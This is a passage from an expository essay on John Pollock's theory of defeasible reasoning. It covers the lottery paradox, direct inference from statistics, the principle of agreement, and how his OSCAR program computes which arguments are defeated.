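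Projectibility matters a great deal to a proof about *any* proposition, although Doerpmund mentions it only to say that it is "of no importance to our discussion". If we can divide P only by using an unrelated lottery, Pollock's rule does not let us deny the cases, as with the President in Guatemala. The proof therefore fails as a general result. It still applies to propositions that divide naturally into projectible cases, and the lottery that sometimes has no winner needs no artificial properties.

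### A theorem about formal solutions

In *Generalizing the Lottery Paradox*, Douven and Williamson (2006) ask whether a better definition of a defeater could solve the problem. They consider proposals on which we may accept a highly probable proposition unless a certain kind of defeater applies to it. On Pollock's proposal, leaving projectibility aside, the defeater is membership in a minimal contradictory set of highly probable propositions. Douven and Williamson show that every highly probable proposition that is not certain belongs to such a set. The other members are the artificial claims, which have the form "either the proposition is false or ticket 1 loses", and so on for each ticket.

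Excluding these sets by requiring that any two members count against each other would bring the contradiction back in another form. Suppose there are a thousand independent claims, each 99 percent probable. The claim that at least one of them is false is then over 99.9 percent probable. Because no two of the original claims count against each other, collective defeat would no longer apply to the set, and we could accept all 1,001 claims, although they cannot all be true.

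Douven and Williamson's theorem shows that no purely formal repair can work. They call a property of propositions structural if it depends only on logical relations and probabilities, meaning that it survives any rearrangement of the propositions that preserves "and", "not" and every probability. The theorem assumes that there are finitely many equally likely possibilities and that the conjunction of any two acceptable propositions is acceptable. Under these assumptions, if some structural property is enough to make a proposition acceptable, and at least one proposition with a probability below 1 has that property, then a contradiction is acceptable too.

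The raffle illustrates the proof. Let the blue tickets be numbers 1 to 200 and the red ones 201 and 202, and suppose "the winner is blue" is acceptable because of some structural property. Exchanging tickets 1 and 201 gives "the winner is ticket 201 or one of the blue tickets from 2 to 200". This proposition has the same probability and logical form as the original, so it has the same structural property and is also acceptable. But it excludes ticket 1. We can do the same for every other blue ticket. Together, the new propositions exclude all the blue tickets and the original excludes both red ones, so they jointly imply that no ticket will win.

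Allowing people to join beliefs only when the result is consistent does not help much. We could still consistently join the original proposition with the new ones for tickets 1 to 199, and we would then believe that ticket 200 will win. The theorem assumes a finite number of equally likely possibilities, but Douven and Williamson prove a similar result for infinite cases in which nearly all the probability belongs to finitely many equally likely possibilities.

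Projectibility lets Pollock avoid the theorem. "Blue" is projectible, but "ticket 201 or a blue ticket other than ticket 1" looks much like "grue". His rule can accept a conclusion that uses the first property and reject one that uses the second, even though they have the same probability and the same logical relations. Projectibility is therefore not structural, and the theorem does not apply to his full theory. His theory may still give wrong answers, since the raffle and Tweety examples raise problems for it without using any artificial properties.

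The lack of a definition of projectibility is a particular problem for Pollock because, as Douven and Williamson note, he held that a theory of rationality is correct only if it can be implemented. He built his program OSCAR in line with this view. A programmer could give such a program a list of projectible properties, but she could not work out from Pollock's theory which properties to include.

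### Other solutions

The strictest alternative is to accept only what is certain given our evidence, which is how Douven and Williamson describe Williamson's earlier view. On that view, anything we know is part of our evidence and has a probability of 1, so conjoining known propositions never lowers their probability. We may then believe neither that a ticket will lose nor that the raffle winner is blue. This avoids both paradoxes but leaves open when a high probability below 1 is enough.

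In the collection *Lotteries, Knowledge, and Rational Belief*, Dana Nelkin argues that a high statistical probability alone never entitles us to believe something. Her view explains why we should not believe that a ticket will lose, however large the lottery is. But Pollock could not accept this view without giving up the statistical syllogism and his derivation of induction, which depends on it.

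The collection also has a chapter on stability, an idea that the philosopher Hannes Leitgeb has developed. Roughly, a belief is stable if its probability would stay above one half after we learned anything compatible with it. "The winner is blue" is stable if we distinguish only the colors, but not if we distinguish all the tickets. In that case we might learn that the winner is ticket 1, 201 or 202, and the probability of blue would then be one third, as in Doerpmund's proof. What we may believe therefore depends on which possibilities we distinguish. That is awkward, but it fits how we talk about raffles, where someone may be confident that the winner is blue until we start going through the tickets one by one.

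Kyburg's solution still has supporters. The computer scientist Billington (2026), in *Plausible Reasoning and First-Order Plausible Logic*, makes it a requirement on any logic for reasoning about what is likely. In his three-ticket lottery, ticket 1 will probably lose and so will ticket 2, but if both lose, ticket 3 wins, which is unlikely. Such a logic therefore must not have a rule that lets us join any two likely conclusions. Billington does allow us to join a likely conclusion to an established fact, since the result is just as likely. In his logic "likely" need only mean true more often than not, a lower standard than Pollock had in mind for belief, but Kyburg's million tickets raise the same problem at a much higher standard.

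This approach handles the preface paradox more naturally than Pollock's does. The author can believe each of his claims, believe that the book contains a mistake, and pay for a proofreader. But he has to be careful when he deduces something from many of his claims at once. Pollock thought this was too restrictive, but careful people already do this when they check the result of a long calculation, even though they were confident of every step.

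## Direct inference and the principle of agreement, 1983 to 1990

A doctor can use the statistical syllogism to decide what to believe about Boris, but she needs a probability to decide whether a test is worth its cost. Reichenbach and Kyburg had rules for moving directly from a statistic to a probability for one individual. In *A theory of direct inference*, Pollock (1983) gave precise versions of Reichenbach's two principles. A year later he described an inference from one generic probability to another, which he called nonclassical direct inference. In his 1990 book he reversed the usual order by first justifying nonclassical direct inference, using the statistical syllogism and his calculus of proportions, and then deriving the probabilities of single cases from it. Pollock was surprised to find that direct inference needed no separate basic rule. He also thought that probabilists had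 entirely overlooked the nonclassical kind.

### Most subsets resemble the whole set

The derivation uses a fact about counting that Pollock called the principle of agreement. In a large set, almost all subsets have nearly the same proportion of As as the whole set. More exactly, for any margin δ and any small share ε, if a finite set B is large enough, then the proportion ρ(A, X) is within δ of ρ(A, B) for at least 1 − ε of B's subsets X.

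Suppose that 3,000 of 10,000 marbles are red. We can form any subset by deciding, for each marble, whether to include it. Most ways of doing this include about half of the red marbles and about half of the others, because there are more ways to choose about half of a collection than to choose much more or much less. There are nearly 800 times as many ways to choose 1,500 of the 3,000 red marbles as there are to choose 1,400. Taking half of each group leaves the proportion of red at 30 percent. About 95 percent of all the subsets are between 29.1 and 30.9 percent red. With a million marbles, 30 percent of them red, the same share of subsets would be within a tenth of a percentage point of 30 percent.

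There are many exceptions. The subsets that contain only red marbles number 2³⁰⁰⁰, which has more than 900 digits. But there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ subsets in total, so the all-red ones are a negligible share.

### From finite sets to infinite ones

Pollock's probabilities are proportions of physically possible things, and he assumes there are infinitely many of these, so he needs a version of the principle for infinite sets. If B is infinite and ρ(A, B) = p, then for every δ > 0, the proportion of B's subsets in which the proportion of As is within δ of p is 1.

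In 1990 he derived this from strong axioms that he trusted less than the principle itself. He later used only the more modest axioms for finite sets, lists, projections and pairs, together with the standard rules for conditional probability. Pollock sets out the argument in full for a simpler principle. Applied to a set B in which 30 percent of the members are A, it goes as follows:

1. By the Finite Set Principle, we can count lists of members instead of subsets. By the Crossproduct Principle, the share of three-member lists with the pattern "A, A, not A" is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.7, or 6.3 percent. Adding up such patterns for longer lists shows that almost all large finite samples from B contain about 30 percent As.
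2. By the finite principle of agreement, almost all subsets of such a sample also contain about 30 percent As.
3. By the Projection Principle, this also holds when we take all the samples together.
4. Suppose that only a proportion s of B's subsets contained about 30 percent As. Then in most large samples, only about that proportion of the subsets would contain about 30 percent As. But almost all of them do, so s must be 1.

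The last step requires more than Pollock has proved. Step 1 shows that a large sample resembles B, but not that the subsets of the sample resemble the subsets of B. The Crossproduct Principle could probably fill this gap if we treat each subset of B as a pair, made up of its part inside the sample and its part outside. This requires proportions to stay the same when we replace subsets with pairs. We can prove this by counting for finite sets, but we have to assume it for infinite sets.

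According to the ordinary law of large numbers, the frequency in a long run of trials is probably close to the probability. The law usually requires the trials to be independent, and some people told Pollock that his Crossproduct Principle must tacitly require this too. He replied that they were confusing proportions with probabilities, since for finite sets the principle only describes the result of counting pairs. He is right about finite sets, but for infinite sets proportions can't be found by counting, so the principle is an assumption about ρ, though a natural one.

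The infinite principle covers any margin above zero, but not exact agreement. Of the subsets of the 10,000 marbles, fewer than 2 in every 1,000 are exactly 30 percent red, and exact agreement becomes rarer as the set grows. Pollock could prove exact agreement for infinite sets if he accepted countable additivity, but he rejects it. This rule says that the probability of at least one of an infinite list of mutually exclusive possibilities is the sum of their probabilities. The rule is doubtful for proportions because each whole number is a proportion 0 of the whole numbers, while all of them together are a proportion 1, and adding zeros never gives 1.

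### The driver from Maryland

Pollock now applies the statistical syllogism to properties instead of objects. His example is a twenty-year-old male driver in Maryland, whose probability of having a car accident within a year is 0.07. We would expect this figure to stay the same if we learned that his girlfriend's name is Martha, but the probability calculus does not guarantee that it will. If one such driver in a thousand has a girlfriend named Martha, all or none of the drivers in that smaller group could have accidents and the overall rate could still be 0.07.

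Let B be the property of being a twenty-year-old male driver in Maryland, A the property of having an accident within the year, and C the property of having a girlfriend named Martha. A subproperty of B is a property that, by the laws of nature, only Bs can have. "B and C" is therefore a subproperty of B. By the principle of agreement, for every margin δ above zero,

prob(prob(A/X) is within δ of 0.07 / X is a subproperty of B) = 1.

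This is a second-order probability, a probability about probabilities. It plays the same part in the inference as the reliability of newspapers does when we believe a report. Almost all subproperties of B have an accident rate close to 0.07, and "B and C" is a subproperty of B, so we have a defeasible reason to believe that its rate is close to 0.07. We can repeat this for smaller and smaller margins, and the conclusions together imply that the rate is exactly 0.07. In general, prob(A/B) = r is a defeasible reason to believe that prob(A/B and C) = r.

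We have to combine infinitely many beliefs to reach the exact value. Kyburg, who did not allow beliefs to be combined freely, could stop at the conclusion that the rate is within 0.001 of 0.07, which is close enough for insurance purposes.

Pollock points out that people often reason this way without stating the principle, and that it is equivalent, with a slight qualification, to the common practice of assuming statistical independence.

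### From drivers to one driver

To get from generic probabilities to the probability for one person, Pollock proves a theorem. Let K again be the conjunction of everything the agent is warranted in believing. Then

PROB(Fa) = prob(F / x = a and K).

The right-hand side is a generic probability, but an odd one since only one object can have the property of being a. The theorem follows from how Pollock counts possible instances. The possible instances of "x = a and K" are pairs of a world and an object, one for each world where K is true, with a as the object. The share of these pairs in which the object is F is therefore the share of those worlds in which a is F, which is how Pollock defines PROB(Fa).

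Suppose an insurer wants the probability that Dan, a new customer, will have an accident this year. It knows that Dan is a B, a twenty-year-old male driver in Maryland. Nobody can collect statistics on the property of being Dan with K true. But K includes the fact that Dan is a B, so this property is a subproperty of B, and nonclassical direct inference gives it the same accident rate as B, 0.07. By the theorem, the probability that Dan will have an accident is also 0.07.

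In classical direct inference, if an agent is warranted in believing that a is G, and prob(F/G) = r, then she has a defeasible reason to believe that PROB(Fa) = r. The rule also has a conditional form, which is useful for decisions. If the accident rate is 0.15 among drivers like Dan who buy a motorcycle, the insurer can conclude that the probability of Dan's having an accident, given that he buys one, is 0.15, even if it doesn't know whether he will buy one.

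Pollock's order also changes the old problem about the narrowest class. Kyburg needed a special exception to keep a class with only one member, about which we know almost nothing, from blocking every inference. Pollock wants the probability for the narrowest property, being Dan with everything we know about him, and treats the statistics for broader properties as evidence about that probability. We make the inference because we have no statistics for Dan himself, so their absence is no objection to it.

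### When a narrower statistic is known

Now suppose we also know that the accident rate is 0.12 among Bs who had an accident last year, whom we will call Ds. We want the rate for Ds who have a girlfriend named Martha, but we have no statistics for them.

| Property | Accident rate |
|---|---|
| B: twenty-year-old male driver in Maryland | 0.07, known |
| D: B, and had an accident last year | 0.12, known |
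| E: D, and has a girlfriend named Martha | unknown |

E is a subproperty of both B and D, so we can infer a rate of 0.07 from B or 0.12 from D. Under Pollock's rule of subproperty defeat, if E is a subproperty of D, D is a subproperty of B, and the known rates for D and B differ, then the rate for D undercuts the inference from B. We should therefore expect the rate for E to be 0.12.

We can derive this rule from the defeater for the statistical syllogism. By the principle of agreement, almost all subproperties of D have a rate close to 0.12, so almost none have a rate close to 0.07. The probability that a subproperty has a rate close to 0.07 is therefore 0 for subproperties of D, although it is 1 for subproperties of B in general. Since E is a subproperty of D, the lower probability defeats the inference from B. The two probabilities are compatible because the subproperties of D are a tiny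 share of the subproperties of B. Even if half of 10,000 drivers were Ds, only one in 2⁵⁰⁰⁰ subsets of the drivers would consist entirely of Ds.

Classical direct inference has a matching rule. If the insurer is warranted in believing that Dan had an accident last year, the 0.12 figure undercuts its inference from the 0.07 figure, and the probability for Dan becomes 0.12. If Dan hides the accident, the insurer may continue to use 0.07. If the insurer learns of the accident but then discovers that the 0.12 figure was a clerical error, it loses the defeater and can go back to 0.07.

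Most writers on direct inference, including Pollock, took the preference for narrower classes to be obvious. In *On the Preference for More Specific Reference Classes*, Thorn defends it by arguing that it makes our probabilities more accurate. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 drivers had an accident last year, and that 24 of these and 46 of the other 800 have one this year. We measure the error for each driver as the squared difference between the probability we gave and the outcome, counting an accident as 1 and no accident as 0. If we give every driver a probability of 0.07, the errors add up to 65.1. If we give 0.12 to the 200 and 0.0575 to the rest, they add up to about 64.5. Thorn proves that no policy can do better if it must give the same probability to drivers we cannot tell apart, and that this also holds for many other measures of accuracy. The improvement here is small, but we only need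 to know the rates to get it.

### Arbitrary subsets and ordinary properties

Leeds (1994) was among the early critics of Pollock's system, in *A note on Pollock's system of direct inference*. The step from "almost all subproperties of B agree with B" to "this subproperty agrees with B" most needs defending. The principle of agreement gives every subset equal weight, and Pollock treats a property as a set of pairs of worlds and objects, so any collection of possible drivers, however arbitrary, counts as a property.

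People could ask about almost none of these properties. A set of 10,000 drivers has about 10³⁰¹⁰ subsets, but a vocabulary of 50,000 words gives only about 10⁴⁷⁰ strings of up to a hundred words, most of them nonsense. So the principle of agreement would still be true even if every property we could describe in a hundred words had an accident rate far from 0.07. We also don't choose the properties we ask about arbitrarily. An insurer, for example, asks about earlier accidents because it expects them to make a difference to the accident rate.

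Pollock sometimes heard a related objection, that his proofs must hide an assumption about uniform distributions. He answered, "I gave the proof. Where is the gap supposed to be?" This is a fair reply about the theorem, which is only about counting subsets. The objection applies better to his use of the theorem, which he has to defend by appeal to the statistical syllogism. The syllogism does not require the case to be chosen at random. Just as Boris did not have to be a random Slavic man, "has a girlfriend named Martha" does not have to be a random subproperty. We only need to lack information that makes agreement less likely.

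But we often do have such information. Suppose an actuary has checked 200 traits in her company's records and found that for 60 of them, the accident rate differs from the general rate by more than 0.01. This is evidence that only about 70 percent of recorded traits agree with the general rate to within 0.01. If "recorded trait" is projectible, this evidence defeats her inference about the next trait in the records, because that inference relied on a probability of 1. She can still expect the next trait to agree, but her reason is much weaker and comes from the records instead of the theorem.

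The same is true of most people who hear about Martha. They know something about names, for instance that they vary with age and religion but have no direct effect on driving. This knowledge is a much better reason to keep the figure of 0.07 than the number of arbitrary subsets is. Pollock's theory allows for this, since it lets experience defeat the default. But the theorem by itself then supports a conclusion only for people who know very little about the kind of property in question.

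Thorn's alternative avoids some of Pollock's assumptions but not this difficulty. He reverses Pollock's order again, starting from direct inference about single cases. He then treats the narrower class as a single case, one subset among all those of the same size. In his example, 25 of the 100 soldiers in a company are non-commissioned officers (NCOs), and we want to know the rate in its ten-member command unit. Groups of ten are too small for almost all of them to resemble the company. About 4.8 percent of the possible groups contain no NCOs, 18.1 percent contain one, and only about 56 percent contain two or three. But the average rate across all possible groups is exactly 25 percent, so Thorn takes 25 percent as the expected rate for the command unit. His method needs no infinite sets and does not require almost all groups to agree with the whole. But it still treats the command unit as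 an ordinary group of ten soldiers, and anyone who knows that armies choose command units partly by rank has reason to doubt that it is one.

Experience cannot deal with every misleading property. One example is being a B who either is Dan or has an accident this year, which has the same form as "this theorem or a false one". The accident rate among such Bs is practically 1, and as a subproperty defeater the property would replace the figure of 0.07 for Dan. Being a B who either is Dan or has no accident this year would defeat 0.07 equally well, but the accident rate among those Bs is practically 0. We would then have two contradictory figures for Dan and no reason to prefer either.

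In *Probable Probabilities*, Pollock states his rules for direct inference without any projectibility condition that would exclude such properties. Thorn observes that the later theory still depends on projectibility, because it depends on the statistical syllogism. The restriction must therefore apply to the second-order inference. It must allow "subproperty of D" to be a defeater when D is having had an accident last year, but not when D is being Dan or having an accident this year. Pollock assumes that his second-order probabilities meet the projectibility condition, but this assumption gives no way to separate these cases.

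He could reply that we can construct a property of this kind around any driver, so Dan's having one is no evidence about his driving. That seems right when our only reason for thinking that Dan has the property is that he is Dan. But such a property can be good evidence when we learn in another way that he has it, as with the colleague's answer about the light bulb. Freitag's account of projectibility can explain this difference, but Pollock's rules refer only to the properties and their rates.

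## OSCAR: a program that reasons defeasibly, 1987 to 2009

In *Self-Defeating Arguments*, Pollock aimed to produce both a philosophical theory of defeasible reasoning and a program, OSCAR, that put the theory into practice. OSCAR would test whether his epistemology was complete enough to run. An author can miss gaps in a theory of reasoning because readers fill them in with common sense, but a programmer who tries to implement the theory soon finds them. Pollock also wanted OSCAR to be the basis for a general agent that could form beliefs, make plans and act while ignorant of most facts about its surroundings.

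Pollock worked out his first formal account of defeat in 1979. He later explained that he did not publish it at the time because he knew nothing about artificial intelligence and did not think anyone would be interested. Computer scientists were about to take up the same subject under the name "nonmonotonic logic". Prakken and Horty write in *An appreciation of John Pollock's work on the computational study of argument* that if he had published it promptly, his system would have been one of the first of any kind in that field.

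### The parts of the program

The core of OSCAR is a general-purpose reasoner. A user gives it premises, questions, and reason schemas with their defeaters. Reason schemas are general patterns of inference, such as the statistical syllogism. The program reasons forward from the premises and backward from the questions. To establish "P and Q", for example, it searches separately for P and for Q, then for anything that would establish either, until the backward search reaches something it has already inferred.

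OSCAR plans with the same reasoner. In *The Theoretical Basis*, a chapter of the OSCAR manual, Pollock explains that the program treats adopting a plan as believing that the plan should be adopted. It can then withdraw a plan like any other conclusion, for instance when it finds a better one. The manual describes the reasoner and its connections to action as fully implemented, but the planning level as unfinished. Pollock also allowed for "quick and inflexible" shortcuts, which explicit reasoning could overrule, but the version described in the manual contained none.

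Geoff Sutcliffe, who maintains a standard library of test problems for theorem provers, chose 212 of them to compare OSCAR with Otter, a well-known specialist prover, on the same hardware. OSCAR was on average 40 times faster. It solved 16 problems that Otter could not, and Otter solved 3 that OSCAR could not. But the comparison tested only deduction. To test defeasible reasoning, Pollock used small examples in which he thought the right answer was obvious, and he changed the theory when it got one wrong.

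One larger application was the frame problem, which is how to reason efficiently about what an action leaves unchanged. This problem had first led computer scientists to defeasible reasoning. An agent that plans to cross a room and flip a light switch has to assume that the switch will stay where it is in the meantime. Writing an axiom for every such fact is hopeless. Moving a toy block does not normally change its color, for example, but it might if an open can of paint is balanced on top. Pollock instead gave OSCAR a defeasible reason to believe that whatever was true earlier is still true, and this reason weakens as time passes.

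Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott had shown in 1986 that a rule of this kind is not enough. Suppose we check that a gun is loaded, point it at Jones and pull the trigger. We can expect the gun to have stayed loaded, in which case Jones will die. But we can also expect Jones to stay alive, in which case the gun must have become unloaded. The two arguments defeat each other, so we cannot predict his death. Pollock's solution, which he implemented in 1998, was to add another undercutting defeater, by which a known cause of a change defeats the expectation that things will stay as they were.

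### Inference graphs

OSCAR records its reasoning in an inference graph. Each node is a conclusion reached by one particular argument, so a conclusion with two arguments has two nodes. Support links connect a node to its grounds, the earlier nodes that directly support it. Defeat links run from a defeater to the node it attacks. Three rules for working out which nodes are defeated look obvious:

1. A premise that nothing attacks is undefeated.
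2. A node is undefeated if all its grounds are undefeated and all its defeaters are defeated.
3. A node is defeated if any of its grounds is defeated or any of its defeaters is undefeated.

These rules work for the swans, where nothing attacks Simon's remark about Herbert and the induction is therefore restored.

These rules fail when Jones says that it is raining and Smith, who is equally reliable, says that it is not. To find the status of "it is raining" we first need the status of "it is not raining", and vice versa. We should also believe neither man, but if both conclusions are defeated, the second rule counts each as undefeated because its only defeater is defeated.

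Pollock's 1987 definition, as Prakken and Horty set it out, dealt with this by classing arguments as "in" or "out" at successive levels. At level 0, every argument is in except those that defeat themselves. At each later level, an argument is in if no argument that was in at the previous level defeats it. An argument is ultimately undefeated if it is in at every level from some point on. The two arguments about the rain are in at level 0, out at level 1, in at level 2 and so on forever, so neither is ultimately undefeated.

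### Status assignments

In 1994, Pollock replaced the levels with a definition that considers every consistent way of applying the three rules. A partial status assignment labels some or all of the nodes "defeated" or "undefeated", subject to these conditions:

- Every premise that nothing attacks is labeled "undefeated".
- A node is labeled "undefeated" if and only if all its grounds are labeled "undefeated" and all its defeaters "defeated".
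- A node is labeled "defeated" if and only if at least one of its grounds is labeled "defeated" or at least one of its defeaters "undefeated".

A status assignment is a partial status assignment that we cannot extend by labeling more nodes. A node is undefeated if every status assignment labels it "undefeated", and otherwise it is defeated. A defeated node is provisionally defeated if some assignments label it "undefeated", in which case it can still defeat other nodes, and defeated outright if none do. A node that every assignment labels "defeated" cannot affect other nodes, but a node that stays unlabeled can still stop us from accepting the nodes it attacks.

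With Jones and Smith, we can label either "it is raining" or "it is not raining" undefeated, and the other must then be defeated. Leaving both unlabeled breaks no condition, but we could extend that labeling, so it is not a status assignment. There are therefore two status assignments, and both conclusions are provisionally defeated.

In a fair lottery with three tickets and exactly one winner, each ticket has a two-thirds chance of losing, which gives us a weak reason to believe that it will lose. If tickets 2 and 3 lose, ticket 1 wins, so the beliefs that they will lose support a defeater for the belief that ticket 1 will lose. The same goes for the other tickets.

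Suppose we label all three beliefs "undefeated". All three defeaters are then undefeated too, so the beliefs should have been defeated. Suppose instead we label the beliefs about tickets 1 and 2 "defeated". The argument that ticket 1 wins uses the belief about ticket 2, so it fails, and nothing is left to defeat the belief that ticket 1 will lose. Labeling all three "defeated" fails in the same way. We can only label exactly one of them "defeated":

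| Assignment | Ticket 1 loses | Ticket 2 loses | Ticket 3 loses | Undefeated defeater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | defeated | undefeated | undefeated | ticket 1 wins |
| Second | undefeated | defeated | undefeated | ticket 2 wins |
| Third | undefeated | undefeated | defeated | ticket 3 wins |

Each belief about a ticket is defeated in at least one row, so all three are provisionally defeated. An argument that *no* ticket wins would need all three beliefs. Since every row has a defeated one, that argument is defeated in every assignment and cannot make us doubt the newspaper that told us about the lottery.

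Checking every possible labeling is impractical, because a graph of only 30 nodes has about 200 trillion of them when each node may be defeated, undefeated or unlabeled. OSCAR starts from the unattacked premises, applies the rules as far as they go, and tries both labels for a node only when it gets stuck. For the book with three claims in the preface paradox, it first tried both labels for "the book contains a mistake". All the other labels followed from "defeated", but OSCAR could not finish from "undefeated" without taking that label back. It therefore reported a single assignment, in which all three claims are undefeated.

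### Arguments that defeat themselves

In standard logic, a contradiction entails everything, so "it is raining" and "it is not raining" together entail that the President is not in Guatemala. In one of Pollock's earlier versions, anything inferred from provisionally defeated nodes could itself be provisionally defeated and still defeat other nodes. Two friends who disagreed about the weather would then have prevented us from believing a newspaper report that the President is in Guatemala, or any other defeasible conclusion.

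Pollock's first remedy was the special rule that an argument whose own steps defeat one another cannot defeat anything else. The same rule protects the newspaper's report of the lottery. Status assignments make the rule unnecessary here, because every assignment labels either "it is raining" or "it is not raining" as defeated.

The special rule also gave the wrong result in a case Pollock describes. Robert says the elephant beside him looks pink. People generally tell the truth, so we infer that it does look pink, and therefore that it is pink. But we also know that Robert becomes unreliable around pink elephants, so this conclusion undercuts our reason for believing him. If we just discard the undercutting step as self-defeating, nothing defeats the earlier steps, and we have to believe the elephant is pink while ignoring what follows from that belief.

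Under the new definition, "the elephant looks pink" cannot be labeled "undefeated", because the rest of the argument would then defeat it. It cannot be labeled "defeated" either, because its defeater would then fail. It stays unlabeled, and we do not believe it because no assignment labels it "undefeated". Pollock allowed partial assignments for this reason. Raymond Reiter's default logic, a leading rival from 1980, requires a complete set of acceptable conclusions. No such set exists in this case, so Robert's remark would affect the status of everything else we believe.

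The gaps also have odd effects. In an example from Prakken and Horty, two witnesses, Albert and Bob, each say that the other is unreliable. Albert also says that a suspect hit the victim, and Donald, whose reliability nobody questions, says that he did not. Some assignments label Albert's testimony about the suspect "undefeated" and Donald's "defeated", so we cannot believe Donald. With Carole added, Albert criticizes Bob, Bob criticizes Carole and Carole criticizes Albert. The two labels cannot alternate around a circle of three, so all three criticisms stay unlabeled. Albert's testimony about the suspect can then never be undefeated, so we believe Donald.

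It is hard to see why a third quarreling witness should help Donald. Pollock wrote in *Defeasible Reasoning with Variable Degrees of Justification* (2001) that the different treatment of odd and even circles had "always bothered" him, and he revised the definition again in 2009. Trevor Bench-Capon, another researcher on argumentation, has defended the different treatment, arguing that odd circles are paradoxes and even ones are dilemmas.

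Martin Caminada found a more damaging case in 2005. Suppose two witnesses each say that they themselves are unreliable, and one adds that it is raining and the other that it is not. Both claims about the weather stay unlabeled, and so does anything we deduce from the two together, including "the President is not in Guatemala". An unlabeled defeater is enough to stop us from believing the newspaper, and Pollock had introduced status assignments to avoid that result.

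### The weakest link

These definitions treat all reasons as equally strong. To compare arguments of different strengths, Pollock used the weakest-link rule, which he had also applied to lotteries. Under this rule, a deductive argument is as strong as its least justified premise. A defeasible inference from P to Q can be rewritten as a defeasible argument for "if P, then Q", followed by a deduction of Q. The conditional is as strong as the reason behind it, so the strength of the whole argument is the lowest number assigned to any of its premises or reasons.

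Many philosophers would multiply probabilities instead, at least when the premises are independent. Pollock objects that 100 independent premises, each with a probability of 0.99, would then support their conjunction only to degree 0.37. Yet an engineer does not hesitate to calculate the size of a girder from a hundred measurements. Pollock also imagines someone who counts 100 apples in a barrel and is justified to degree 0.95 in believing of each object that it is an apple. Multiplication would give her a justification of only 0.006 for believing that there are 100 apples.

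The apple example seems to support the opposing view. If 5 percent of her judgments are wrong, about five of the 100 objects are not apples, and she should not believe that she has counted 100 apples. We trust ordinary counts because people mistake other things for apples far less than 5 percent of the time. Engineers leave safety margins because small errors can add up.

Pollock gives a better argument, based on computation, in *Defeasible Reasoning and Degrees of Justification*, published after his death. He points out that we cannot multiply degrees of justification without knowing which conclusions are independent. Joining "P and Q" to "Q and P", for example, should not lower the degree of justification, because the two are equivalent. But no procedure can detect every equivalence in first-order logic, the logic of "all" and "some", and even simpler equivalences can take very long to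 find. People quickly sense how well supported a belief is, without explicit calculation. Pollock concluded that the computation must be something as simple as taking the minimum.

This is a good reason not to require a working reasoner to use exact probabilities, but it does not show that the minimum is a good substitute. A conjunction can never be more probable than its least probable member, so if strengths are read as probabilities, Pollock's rule always gives the highest possible value.

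Pollock also held that when we have two arguments for the same conclusion, the stronger one alone sets the degree of justification. If Carlos and Susan both come in and say that it is raining, we are more confident than if only one had, but he thought this was because we have a further argument, based on how often such joint reports are true. We know that people who agree independently are usually right. When two known jokers agree on something surprising, we believe them less.

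### Defeaters that only weaken

In 1995 Pollock still treated defeat as all or nothing, so a defeater slightly weaker than its target had no effect. He changed his mind because of unfair lotteries. In one, ticket 1 has a one-in-a-million chance of winning and nine other tickets share the rest equally. We have a reason of strength 0.999999 to believe that ticket 1 will lose. The opposing argument, that ticket 1 will win because all the others will lose, has a weakest link of only 0.889. In a second lottery, ticket 1 has the same chance but there are 9,999 other tickets, which raises the weakest link of the opposing argument to 0.9999. (Pollock gives each of these tickets a chance of 0.000011, which is too low for the total to reach 1.) Pollock thought that we are less justified in believing that ticket 1 will lose in the second lottery. Someone who equates justification with probability would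 disagree, because ticket 1 is equally likely to lose in both.

Pollock's new rule subtracts the strength of the opposing argument. An unopposed argument keeps its full strength, and an argument whose opposition is at least as strong is left with none. Pollock also assumed that adding the same amount to both strengths doesn't change the result, so an argument of strength 9 against one of strength 4 is equivalent to 5 against 0, which leaves 5.

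For simple disagreements, the rule can agree with probability theory. Suppose a forecaster who is right 90 percent of the time predicts rain, and a man with a sore bunion who is right 80 percent of the time predicts none. If rain was as likely as not beforehand and their errors are independent, the odds of rain are 9 to 1 divided by 4 to 1, or 2.25 to 1. Pollock's rule subtracts strengths, so it gives the same answer if we measure strength by the logarithm of the odds, because subtracting logarithms divides the odds. But if both predict rain, probability theory multiplies the odds and gives 36 to 1. Pollock does not add strengths when witnesses agree, so his answer stays at 9 to 1 until we learn how often their joint predictions are right.

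Subtraction also lets two defeaters succeed together where neither would alone. An insurer knows that Helen is a woman, and is slightly less sure that she drives recklessly. The accident rate is 3 percent for women and 10 percent for women who drive recklessly. Suppose the argument for 3 percent has strength 10, and the argument for 10 percent has strength 8. On these strengths, the argument for 3 percent would win, even though it doesn't take her driving into account. But her recklessness also supports a subproperty defeater of strength 8, which reduces the argument for 3 percent to strength 2, so the argument for 10 percent wins.

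The change reversed one of Pollock's earlier results. Suppose Jones and Smith heard the same forecast but disagree about whether it predicted rain, and we hear a second forecast of dry weather. With status assignments, the disputed forecast is only provisionally defeated and can still stop us from believing the second one. With subtraction, the disputed forecast has no strength left, so we believe the second. Pollock was inclined to prefer this answer but did not find it obvious, and participants at a workshop he attended reached no consensus. In his later survey, he wrote that this treatment of strength might be correct but that he had not yet added it to OSCAR.

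### Keeping probability

In *Arguments and Their Strength*, Verheij starts from Pollock's reasons and defeaters but defines them by ordinary probability. The strength of a reason is the probability of its conclusion given its premises. Any reason with a strength above 0 is defeasible, and one with a strength of 1 is conclusive. A further fact defeats a reason if adding it to the premises reduces the strength to 0 or makes the premises impossible. A fact that lowers the strength without defeating the reason is a diminisher.

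Verheij gives up the rule that we may always join two supported conclusions. Each lottery ticket will very probably lose, but the probability that they all will is 0, so the paradox does not arise. This is close to Kyburg's answer. Verheij also objects that the weakest-link rule can support a contradiction. If a premise supports a conclusion to degree 0.7 and its denial to degree 0.3, the rule gives their conjunction a strength of 0.3, although its probability is 0. Pollock would not count 0.3 as a reason at all, and he relies on defeaters to eliminate contradictions, but the example shows how much his theory depends on them.

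Pollock objected that probability theory makes every theorem certain. Verheij replies by distinguishing what an ideal standard supports from what anyone has justified. By the ideal standard, Fermat's last theorem was always certain, but nobody had justified it until Andrew Wiles found a proof. This distinction preserves probability as a standard for judging arguments, but it does not settle how strongly a program should believe a theorem it has not yet proved.

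Verheij's reformulation also loses most of what Pollock meant by undercutting. Red light undercuts the inference that a red-looking object is red, but the object may still be red, so the probability that it is red does not fall to 0. Verheij therefore counts red light as only a diminisher. When the premises remain possible, his defeaters make the conclusion certainly false, so they all rebut as well as undercut. Prakken, in *Probabilistic Strength of Arguments with Structure*, keeps more of the structure of arguments. He takes the probability of an argument to be the probability that all its premises and conclusions are true together, so long arguments again get the low values that Pollock objected to.

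### Acting before the reasoning is finished

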